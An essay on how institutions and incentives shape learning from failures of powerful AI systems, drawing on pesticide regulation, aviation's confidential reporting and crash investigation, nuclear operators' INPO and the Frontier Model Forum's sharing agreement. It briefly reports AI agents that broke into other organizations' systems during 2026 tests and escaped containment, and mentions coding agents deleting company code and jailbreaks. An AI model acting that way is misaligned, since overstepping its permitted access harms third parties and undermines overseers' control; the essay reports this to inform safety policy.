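# How institutions, incentives and deployment practices enable or block feedback loops on powerful AI systems

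## What learning from failure requires

In the study of technological safety, a feedback loop is the process by which a failure in use leads to a change that makes the next failure less likely. Most technologies became tolerably safe this way. People used them, something went wrong, and somebody changed the design or the rules. Powerful AI systems, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents, now go through the same process. How well it works for them depends partly on technical methods for finding and fixing faults. It also depends on laws, reporting channels, outsiders' access to the models, and competition among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Other factors are how those companies release their models and the consequences they face for admitting a mistake.

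Early pesticide use in the United States is an example of a feedback loop that worked. Beekeepers noticed their bees dying soon after farmers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Orchardists doubted the beekeepers at first but listened because they needed the bees for pollination. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed as usual, and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over before spraying, and orchardists quickly complied. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States handled five risky technologies, describes this case alongside much slower ones. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.

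For AI, such a loop draws on incidents and near misses. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A coding agent that deletes a company's code has caused an incident. If a permission check stops the deletion, the event is a near miss, and the company can learn nearly as much from it. Usage varies, though. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both and call the damaging ones "harm events". They found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Each law has its own definition and its own reporting threshold, the severity at which it requires a report.

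### The steps of the loop

The feedback loop has eight steps. If the process stops at any of them, the next user is about as exposed to the failure as the last one was.

1. The failure is survivable, so that someone is left to learn from it. Containment helps. When the US National Institutes of Health regulated early gene-splicing (recombinant DNA) research, it required both physical and biological containment, so that an organism released in an experiment would be very unlikely to establish itself outside. Worldwide release before anyone has looked for side effects does the opposite: ozone-depleting chemicals were in use for years before anyone suspected them.

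2. Someone notices it. Observers with a stake of their own are valuable here, as the beekeepers were. Thin funding for monitoring breaks this step. In the 1980s American firms used more than sixty thousand chemicals commercially, and scientists had adequately tested about two thousand of them for causing cancer.

3. Someone records it in a usable form. US agencies began routine audits of independent testing laboratories after they discovered flawed and even fraudulent toxicology tests. Records kept without the cooperation of the companies involved tend to be poor. Wei and Heim make this complaint about the public databases of AI incidents, which often lack the details that safety learning needs.

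4. The record reaches someone able to act. This works better when the channel for learning is separate from the channel for punishment. If a voluntary report goes straight to an agency that can fine the reporter, people stop reporting, and for that reason Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems.

5. Investigators find the cause. They need the authority and money to run a controlled test, of which the netted tree was a cheap example. Changing several things at once defeats them. Morone and Woodhouse imagine a police department that puts more officers in the subways and then sees crime fall: the cause could be the officers, the economy or the weather. A developer that changes a model's training data, instructions and filters in one update has the same problem. Wei and Heim judge that incident investigation in AI is still immature.

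6. Someone makes a fix. Pressure with a price attached helps. In 1925 a British family fell ill from arsenic on imported American apples, the British government threatened an embargo, and the American shippers' association limited arsenic on export fruit. Political protection works against a fix: residues on fruit sold within the United States stayed above the British limit because the farm lobby was strong in Congress.

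7. Others receive the fix. The orchardists had agricultural advisers whose job was to spread such lessons. American nuclear utilities had reactors from several vendors, partly custom-designed for each site, so in many respects each utility had to learn on its own.

8. Someone checks that the fix works. Regulators of gene-splicing research ran tests, adjusted the rules, and tested again. A target that nobody can measure makes checking impossible. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal for reactors so demanding that an industry of one hundred reactors would have needed hundreds of years of operation to show that it had met the goal.

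### A worked example

In this invented example, an industry has 1,000 near misses in a year. Staff notice 40% of them (400) and report 30% of those (120). Investigators explain half of the reported cases (60), developers fix half of the explained ones (30), and companies share 40% of the fixes (12). None of these rates looks scandalous on its own, but together they mean that 988 of the 1,000 near misses lead to no shared fix.

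Doubling the reporting rate to 60% would give 24 shared fixes. Doubling any other rate would have the same effect because the rates multiply, but some have more room to rise. Perfect reporting would give 40 shared fixes, the most that improving any single rate could achieve. Perfect noticing or sharing would give 30, and perfect investigation or fixing would give 24. For half of the near misses to end in a shared fix, each of the five rates would have to be about 87%.

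The multiplication is too simple in at least two ways. First, it only holds if investigators can keep up with the reports. If they have the staff for 60 cases a year, 240 reports still yield 60 explanations and 12 shared fixes, and the worst cases may become harder to spot. Something like this happened before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where part of the reactor core melted. A problem similar to the one that set off the accident had occurred several years earlier at another reactor, Davis-Besse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the information, but it also received thousands of reports a year about minor mishaps and flaws, and the information apparently got lost among them.

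The example also ignores repetition, which raises the chance that a cause gets fixed. Suppose the 1,000 near misses come from 50 underlying causes, each arising 20 times a year, and each occurrence has an independent 1.2% chance of producing a shared fix. Each cause then has about a 21% chance of producing at least one shared fix within the year, or about 38% if reporting doubles. A cause that arises only once has a 1.2% chance. A feedback loop with mediocre rates can therefore still reduce common failures, but it does very little about rare ones, which may be the worst.

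Speed matters as well as yield. Loop time is the time from a failure to a checked fix that others have also received, and it matters relative to the interval between models. If loop time is 90 days and a developer releases a new model every 45 days, a failure ten days after one release will be followed by two more models, 35 and 80 days after the failure, before the fix arrives. Either model may have the same flaw, or may differ enough that the fix no longer works. With one new model a year, the same loop would usually finish before the next release. Reactors had a similar problem. According to Morone and Woodhouse, a lesson from one reactor would probably apply to others of the same generation, was less likely to apply to the same vendor's other generations, and was much less likely to apply to reactors of the same general type from other vendors.

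### How much error to accept

People disagreed about how far to rely on learning from failure long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written within days of the Three Mile Island accident, the political scientist Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that a new technology come with a guarantee against mistakes. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote. He argued that people can do nothing new if they must know the outcome beforehand, and he doubted that the steam engine would have survived such a test. In his view, a society builds up safety over time, as early users put up with unreliable first models and later users get the corrected versions. Fewer trials therefore leave more errors in place.

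He also argued that small organizations cannot afford to prove that no harm will occur, because doing so means ruling out one hypothetical after another. Production then concentrates in a few large organizations with uniform methods, and an unexpected hazard that they all miss does more damage than it would have done in a varied industry. He preferred to spend on what he called resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur, and to reserve anticipation for the most likely or most dangerous hazards.

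Wildavsky argues at length in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that resilience usually works better than anticipation, though he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Katzman, reviewing the book for the Cato Journal, was largely persuaded but pointed out that good risk management uses both anticipation and resilience. In his view, anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic. For unfamiliar ones it is difficult or impossible, and a general capacity to respond to emergencies may be more useful. This leaves the case of a technology that is unfamiliar and could also fail catastrophically. Resilience is little help there unless enough survives the first failure to make recovery possible.

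In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control: a technology is easiest to change when least is known about its effects. By the time people discover the bad consequences, he wrote, the technology is often so much a part of economic and social life that "its control is extremely difficult" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 its design or use would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded gasoline. By the time everyone could see these problems decades later, too much else depended on cars for change to be easy.

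Since prediction fails, Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a problem with this advice. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires an estimate of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody has early on. For example, no one in 1908 could have priced a program to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy more modestly proposed that at least some of the options under development should be easy to reverse, and that predictions, as they improve, should guide how much more reversibility to pay for.

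Society has also controlled new technologies better since 1980 than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, industrial democracies have managed many new technologies well because the technologies caused harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that regulators already know how to control. Even in these cases, control usually lagged behind deployment before catching up, which counts as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. The article's harder cases include risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and technologies with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI looks much more like these cases than like a new source of a known pollutant, so the dilemma probably applies to it almost fully. A long loop time makes the problem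 worse because users and businesses build the flawed system into their work while they wait for the fix.

### Caution first, then learning

Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators used a rough combination of caution and trial and error, though the two researchers had expected to find bad regulation. Regulators protected against the worst outcomes, erred on the side of caution, tested risks in advance, set priorities, and learned from experience. As they learned more, they tightened or relaxed their initial precautions to fit the evidence.

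Gene-splicing research came closest to the full system. In the mid-1970s, scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and start epidemics. The National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and allowed the rest with containment matched to their risk. Researchers then tested worst cases, mainly in the bacterial strain that most laboratories used. As reassuring results came in, the agency gradually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements. Nuclear regulation started from a similar philosophy but moved toward tighter rules. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the hazards themselves, since bacteria are far easier to contain and test than a reactor meltdown.

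They conclude from these cases that ordinary trial and error works only if the errors are bearable and intelligible feedback arrives fairly soon. Where either condition fails, they advise changing the situation until it holds. That means limiting the damage first if errors could be severe, running a controlled pilot if causes are hard to separate, and trying several approaches at once if feedback is slow, as the builders of the first atomic bomb did with methods of enriching uranium.

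Here they differ from Wildavsky, who regarded "let's be conservative" as a kind of double counting. A risk assessment already weighs how likely an outcome is against how bad it would be, so extra caution only adds the assessor's preferences without acknowledging them. That objection is fair when the probabilities are reliable. In the early years of gene-splicing nobody had usable probabilities, and the precautions gave researchers time to get them. This sort of caution is also less open to his charge of stultification, because it includes a way to loosen the precautions.

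The evidence for the system is limited. It rests on five American cases, none of which followed the system completely, and gene-splicing turned out to be the easiest of the five. Morone and Woodhouse attribute part of the good record to luck and part to consequences that had not yet arrived. Still, regulatory scholars have continued to propose similar approaches. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions: From Climate to AI* (2026) recommends periodic review and updating as the default for new technologies, with separate planning for extreme risks, such as working through scenarios before they occur. Some writers on AI go further and argue that iteration fails altogether for the most capable systems, because the first serious failure could leave nobody able to correct it.

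For AI developers, the nearest counterpart to the gene-splicing rules is staged release, in which a developer gives a model more users or more abilities step by step while watching what happens. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version iterative deployment. Staged release resembles the gene-splicing rules only if the developer waits long enough between steps for failures to show, and is willing to stop or go back when they do. A developer usually starts with internal deployment, the use of a model within the company before or without public release. This exposes few people, although a model with access to the company's code and computers can do damage there too. Customers, doctors, journalists and regulators do not see the model at this stage, so the developer's own staff have to notice a failure, record it and report it to someone who can stop the work.

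## Aviation's confidential reports and crash investigations

Commercial aviation has the best-known system for getting people to report failures that only they have seen. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system, and the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for it. A third agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. People who want better reporting of AI failures often propose copying the ASRS, the NTSB or both.

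### The near miss at Dulles

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was on its way to Washington National Airport when it diverted to nearby Dulles because of high crosswinds. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 miles out. The captain thought this meant he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, but the controller expected the crew to follow the approach chart, which required a higher altitude until they were closer. The plane hit a Virginia mountainside at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people aboard died. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the captain had noticed a 3,400-foot minimum on the chart but decided it did not apply to him. About half an hour earlier, another airline's pilot had received a similar clearance, asked the controller what altitude was safe, and landed without trouble.

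Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew made the same mistake on the same approach but landed safely, and realized it only when they reviewed the approach afterward. United had started an anonymous, non-punitive reporting program that January, so the crew reported the event. United contacted the Dulles tower and believed afterward that controllers would issue the clearance nearer the airport in future and monitor flights by radar when they had time. It also showed the chart to several other pilots, who all read it correctly. The company therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent a reminder to its own crews, which TWA's pilots never received.

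NASA's histories of the ASRS, including *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), attribute this to the lack of a reporting channel between airlines, but the FAA had also been warned. TWA itself and the US Air Force had told the agency that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no such confusion, but the NTSB concluded that the agency had known of the problem for several years, and listed its failure to act as a contributing factor. A better reporting channel could have warned TWA's pilots, but it would have done less to make the FAA act, since the agency already had the warning.

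The NTSB also heard testimony that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In spring 1975 the FAA responded with a voluntary reporting program, promising on the form to take no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. But pilots still had to report to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA soon recognized that its enforcement role would discourage reporting, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts, and asked NASA to take over. Under an August 1975 agreement, the FAA would provide the money and the protection from penalties, while NASA would set policy and handle the reports. NASA began running the program in April 1976.

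### How a report moves through the system

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. A report goes through six stages:

1. Someone files it, by post or online. Anyone can report, and the report can describe a mistake or just a hazard. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, and controllers sent 266.

2. NASA screens it. Staff forward accounts of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accounts of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with names attached. The promise of confidentiality covers everything else.

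3. NASA removes the names. Each form has a strip with the reporter's identity, which an analyst can use to call with questions. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Staff also delete details that could identify other people in the report.

4. The reporter gets limited protection. The FAA may not use the report for enforcement. If it learns of the same violation some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. To qualify, the pilot must have filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The waiver excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and events that show a lack of competence. It also excludes anyone whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

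5. NASA warns whoever can act. Its analysts are mostly retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots, and NASA bars them from ongoing employment with the FAA or the airlines. When a report suggests a serious hazard, they send an alert to the responsible organization. They sent 36 in February 2026, including 13 about airport facilities or procedures.

6. NASA publishes the lesson, in a monthly bulletin called CALLBACK and in a searchable database of reports without names.

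In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a report he filed after clipping the corner of controlled airspace. Another radio call had blocked part of a controller's message, so he heard permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same mix of ambiguous wording and overlapping calls could have caused a collision on another day. Without his report, there might have been no record of why he had entered the airspace.

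The FAA and NASA both say that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. But NASA does not verify the reports it receives, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. It passes hazards to authorities who can investigate, but cannot itself order a change to a chart or an aircraft. According to InvestigateWest's *Free training*, which describes how journalists analyzed the database, NASA received about five times as many reports as it made public, partly because its budget limited how many it could examine in depth.

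Alerts have also grown much more slowly than reports. By its fiftieth anniversary, the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports, compared with about one for every 135 in 1996. The ratio doesn't measure the system's success rate, since an alert can draw on several reports and many reports describe hazards that everyone knows about.

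### The other channels

The ASRS mostly collects accounts of events that nobody has to report. Airlines must separately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, and a report to the ASRS does not meet that requirement. Many airlines also run their own voluntary reporting programs with the FAA. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of these programs at 262 operators.

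The NTSB establishes what happened in a crash, which NASA does not do. For Flight 514, its investigators had the cockpit voice recording, the flight data recorder and the controllers' testimony. They held a public hearing and sent the FAA 14 recommendations. The board accepts technical help from manufacturers and airlines but writes its own conclusions. It cannot regulate anyone, which leaves it free to criticize the regulator. Federal law also keeps its conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages. In 2025, the NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 new recommendations. Its members finalize major reports in public. The board's chairwoman opened the final meeting on a 2025 collision near Washington by explaining that members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time (Homendy, 2026).

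A third way of learning is to pool data from many airlines, which can reveal hazards without a crash or an admission of error. Since the late 1990s, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA, has looked for hazards across the whole industry and agreed on fixes. It draws on flight-recorder data and voluntary reports that airlines contribute with identifying details removed. For example, the data can show that planes from many airlines descend too steeply at one airport, even though no crew thought its own landing was worth reporting.

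### What the reports have achieved

Flying became much safer as these systems grew, but it is hard to say how much confidential reports contributed. The FAA has attributed an 83% fall in the fatality risk of US commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008 to the safety team's work together with new aircraft, new regulations and other activities. This before-and-after comparison has no control group and doesn't separate the effects of these causes. Economic conditions complicate it further, since Stamolampros, in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, found that accidents and incidents at US airlines are associated with factors such as fuel prices and stock market volatility.

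NASA says the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) contributed considerably to the 1981 rule that bans non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and played a role in the origins of collision-avoidance equipment. But NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable".

There is better evidence on where organizations fail to learn. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European commercial pilots, using mainly qualitative methods. How often pilots reported an error depended on its type, and there were fewest opportunities to learn when the cause was a pilot's poor decision. Confidentiality improved learning. The study covered only pilots who chose to report, and it assessed what organizations could learn from the reports, not whether confidentiality reduced accidents.

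The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. If reports double, flying may have become more dangerous, or crews may have become more willing to speak up. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) argues that voluntary reporting depends on people believing it will produce a meaningful response. If so, a regulator that ignores reports will eventually receive fewer of them, and the decline could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

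There is good evidence that confidential reporting uncovers hazards that would otherwise stay hidden. It probably also lowers the accident rate, but nobody has convincingly isolated that effect.

### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened within this mature system. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. Their written report did not mention the stall warning or the switches they had used. A different crew flew the same plane the next morning and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. As at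 Dulles in 1974, the crew that crashed knew too little about a hazard that an earlier crew had survived, though this time both crews worked for the same airline.

After the crash, the FAA knew the fault was dangerous but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In November it issued an emergency order that told crews how to respond to the fault. In December it estimated in a risk analysis that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of 30 to 45 years. A US House committee made the analysis public a year later. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

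Fifteen crashes in 30 to 45 years is one every two or three years. At that constant rate, the chance of a crash in the 132 days between the two accidents would have been 11% to 17%. The estimate implied a lower chance, because it covered a future fleet of several thousand planes and only a few hundred were flying. So the FAA may have reasoned that Boeing would probably finish in time. That was still a large risk to take with passengers' lives over a fault the agency already understood, and the estimate held only if crews handled the emergency about as well as the FAA assumed.

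Confidential reports could not have added much, because the FAA already knew more about the software than the pilots did. American pilots did send reports about the MAX to the ASRS after the first crash, including one in November 2018 from a captain who complained about how little the manual explained. But the FAA needed a rule for when a known fault is bad enough to stop flights before the fix is ready.

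### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, according to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*. All 64 people on the jet and the three in the helicopter died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

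A helicopter route along the river crossed below the approach to one of the airport's runways. The NTSB calculated after the crash that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could pass about 75 feet below a landing plane. It also searched records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a commercial plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, or about two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

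The board's final findings place most of the responsibility on organizations. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. According to AVweb's summary of the probable cause, the route ran close to a runway approach without procedures to reduce the danger, and several organizations failed to identify and address known risks. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* counts 74 findings and 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and their parent departments.

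This failure differed from the one with the MAX, where FAA engineers had at least added up the risk. Around Washington, the close encounters were in the records, but nobody with the power to move the route had treated them as a pattern that required moving it. Confidential reports from every pilot involved would have given the FAA more evidence of what its own data already showed. The long safe record may even have made things worse, because thousands of encounters without a collision can look like proof that the arrangement works.

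### Copying aviation for AI

Proposals for AI usually borrow two things from aviation, a reporting channel that people can use without being punished and an investigator independent of the industry. Wei and Heim compared nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and suggest that AI may need a separate system for learning, which such a channel would provide. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting because each misses incidents that the others catch. They point out that voluntary reporting in health care left gaps and produced data that nobody could compare. They also propose an independent board to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that existing regulators could address some of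 the risks that incident reports uncover without new AI-specific powers.

Accascina thinks the comparison with the ASRS is sound but that people copy the system incompletely. He was responding to a plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, an industry scheme with no public body in NASA's role. He thinks individual reports should stay confidential and their lessons should be public by default. Otherwise, developers outside the scheme will keep making mistakes that its members already understand.

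Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, made the most serious objection to the analogy. He argued that pilots file reports because filing gives them immunity, and that controllers can see what planes are doing without any report, while AI companies can often choose whether the public learns of a failure. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer these companies immunity after the containment failures that came to light in summer 2026. Accascina called this a very good point and replied only that a common system of record would be better than none.

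Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pilot faces a 60-day suspension and there is a 30% chance that the FAA will discover the violation without a report. Reporting it then spares the pilot 18 days of suspension on average. If the chance of discovery is 1%, reporting spares the pilot little more than half a day, and even a small risk of a leak could outweigh that. A company with the only logs of a failure is close to the second case, because others are unlikely to discover the failure unless the company reports it.

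Other replies are better than Accascina's, although none fully answers the objection. Radar matters less to the ASRS than Flores suggests. The United crew in 1974 discovered their own error after landing and told their company, which is how the tower heard about it. Many ASRS reports concern fatigue or confusing signs, which do not show up on radar. People evidently report for reasons besides immunity, including the hope that someone will fix the problem.

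The immunity is also narrower than critics tend to assume, because it excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. Regulators can still find that a violation occurred, but they waive the penalty. An AI version with the same exclusions would not protect a company whose agent had damaged someone else's systems. It would mainly cover near misses, which lawmakers might find much easier to accept.

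The difference between individuals and companies is harder to overcome. A pilot risks a personal penalty that the FAA can waive. An engineer at an AI company who reports a failure risks being fired or sued for breach of confidentiality, and a regulator's promise not to impose fines prevents neither. An ASRS for AI engineers would therefore need to protect them from their employers. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. Thousands of crews fly similar approaches, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an unusual failure could identify the company even with its name removed. The reporting system's operator could wait to publish until several companies had reported similar failures, but this would lengthen the loop time.

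Crash investigation is a better model than the ASRS for the problem of private logs. Airlines own their flight recorders, but regulations require planes to carry them, and the NTSB takes the recordings after a crash. A law could similarly require AI developers to keep records of what their agents do and give them to an independent investigator after a serious incident. Dixon and Frase suggest exploring automated data collection, which would make such records depend less on what a company chooses to write down. Investigators would still miss a failure that a developer hid or never noticed, unless someone outside the company saw the effects.

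An AI investigator would also need to work faster than the NTSB, which took about a year to reach its conclusions on both Flight 514 and the Washington collision. A developer can release several models in that time. The NTSB can, however, issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation, as it did in March 2025, six weeks after the Washington collision, when it told the FAA that the risk from the helicopter route was intolerable. US law also requires the transportation secretary to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. The secretary can refuse, but must give reasons. Without a similar duty to respond, an AI reporting system could collect excellent reports and still leave hazards in place, as the FAA did despite years of warnings before the Washington collision.

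## Sharing failures among competitors: nuclear operators and AI developers

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water to its steam generators. The reactor's own cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure. The valve stuck open, so the reactor kept losing coolant. Derivan (2014), who was the shift supervisor in the control room, describes the event in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*. The crew cut back the emergency pumps because one gauge suggested the system had plenty of water. After about twenty minutes they realized the valve was open and closed off the line. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel survived.

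Eighteen months later almost the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. This reactor was near full power, and the operators took more than two hours to close off the leak, too late to prevent the meltdown.

Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning got lost inside the company. *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, a memo by Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, responds to newspaper reports that the manufacturer's analyses might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, or made it much less serious, if plant operators had received them in time.

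### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

Before the end of 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit to which every American nuclear operator belongs. One of its jobs is to share operating experience among plants. When a plant reports an unexpected event, INPO's staff decide whether it matters elsewhere and, if it does, tell the other plants what to do about it.

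INPO also inspects how plants are run. By early 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The inspection teams include employees of other utilities, who know the work well enough to spot bad habits and can take good ideas back to their own plants.

INPO rates each plant and keeps the rating confidential, but the chief executives of the other utilities hear about it. The executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting about plant evaluations, where they have to answer for a plant that is doing badly. Claims Journal (2010) credits this private pressure, more than fines or public embarrassment, with making INPO work. The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about two of its coal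 units.

Utilities also have a financial reason to care about the ratings. Their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. INPO had criticized the management of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Even the industry's lobby describes INPO as a supplement to government regulation (NEI Nuclear Notes, 2011).

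### Why utilities were willing to share

For most of INPO's early history, utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so helping another utility run its reactor safely lost them few customers. An accident at that reactor, however, could be very expensive for them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance. An accident could also turn the public and the government against nuclear power.

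The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's conclusion that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". The commission noted that both industries depend entirely on government permission to operate. It also thought no government body could match the companies' technical knowledge, which was a reason for the companies to inspect one another.

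Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear accident anywhere in the country would cost each utility $1 billion, and that sharing one lesson lowers the chance of an accident by half a percentage point. The utility that shares the lesson then saves an expected $5 million in exchange for some staff time.

### What INPO achieved

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and by the 2000s most went a full year without one. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's leaders told the oil spill commission how self-regulation had transformed safety and performance. Self-regulation may well explain part of the improvement. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules on training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a financial reason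 to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns no revenue. As with aviation, there is no comparison group to separate these causes.

INPO has also missed serious problems, including one at Davis-Besse itself. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Other plants had already found similar leaks and corrosion, and the industry had circulated warnings. This time the warnings had reached the plant, but its managers didn't act on them, and neither INPO nor the government's inspectors caught the damage in time.

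Critics object most to INPO's secrecy. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for INPO reports in the agency's files. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992, holding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish. The argument for secrecy is that plant staff speak more frankly to visitors who will not publish what they hear. But secrecy also prevents people living near a reactor from finding out its rating, and independent researchers from checking whether the ratings predict trouble. NASA, by contrast, publishes many of its aviation reports.

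### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The closest thing AI developers have to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and they began with a pilot among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the three categories that the agreement covers:

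- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in models. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and corrupted training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who might attack and how.
- Capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

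A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or improving its defenses. The Forum distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, in which a specific event triggers a formal notice to a government. It thinks voluntary sharing usually suits near misses better, and it warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report.

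A member whose agent had broken out of a test could probably report it to the others under one of these headings. But the Forum describes no deadline for reporting and no visits to check whether other members have the same weakness. It calls the first year's results promising and says the shared information led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no examples.

There is some reason to doubt that confidential sharing among AI developers works. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Justin Philip Flores says in his comment on CircleID that Anthropic did not look for such incidents in its own logs until OpenAI had publicly disclosed one. If he is right, it took a competitor's public admission to prompt the search, even after sixteen months of confidential sharing.

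### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

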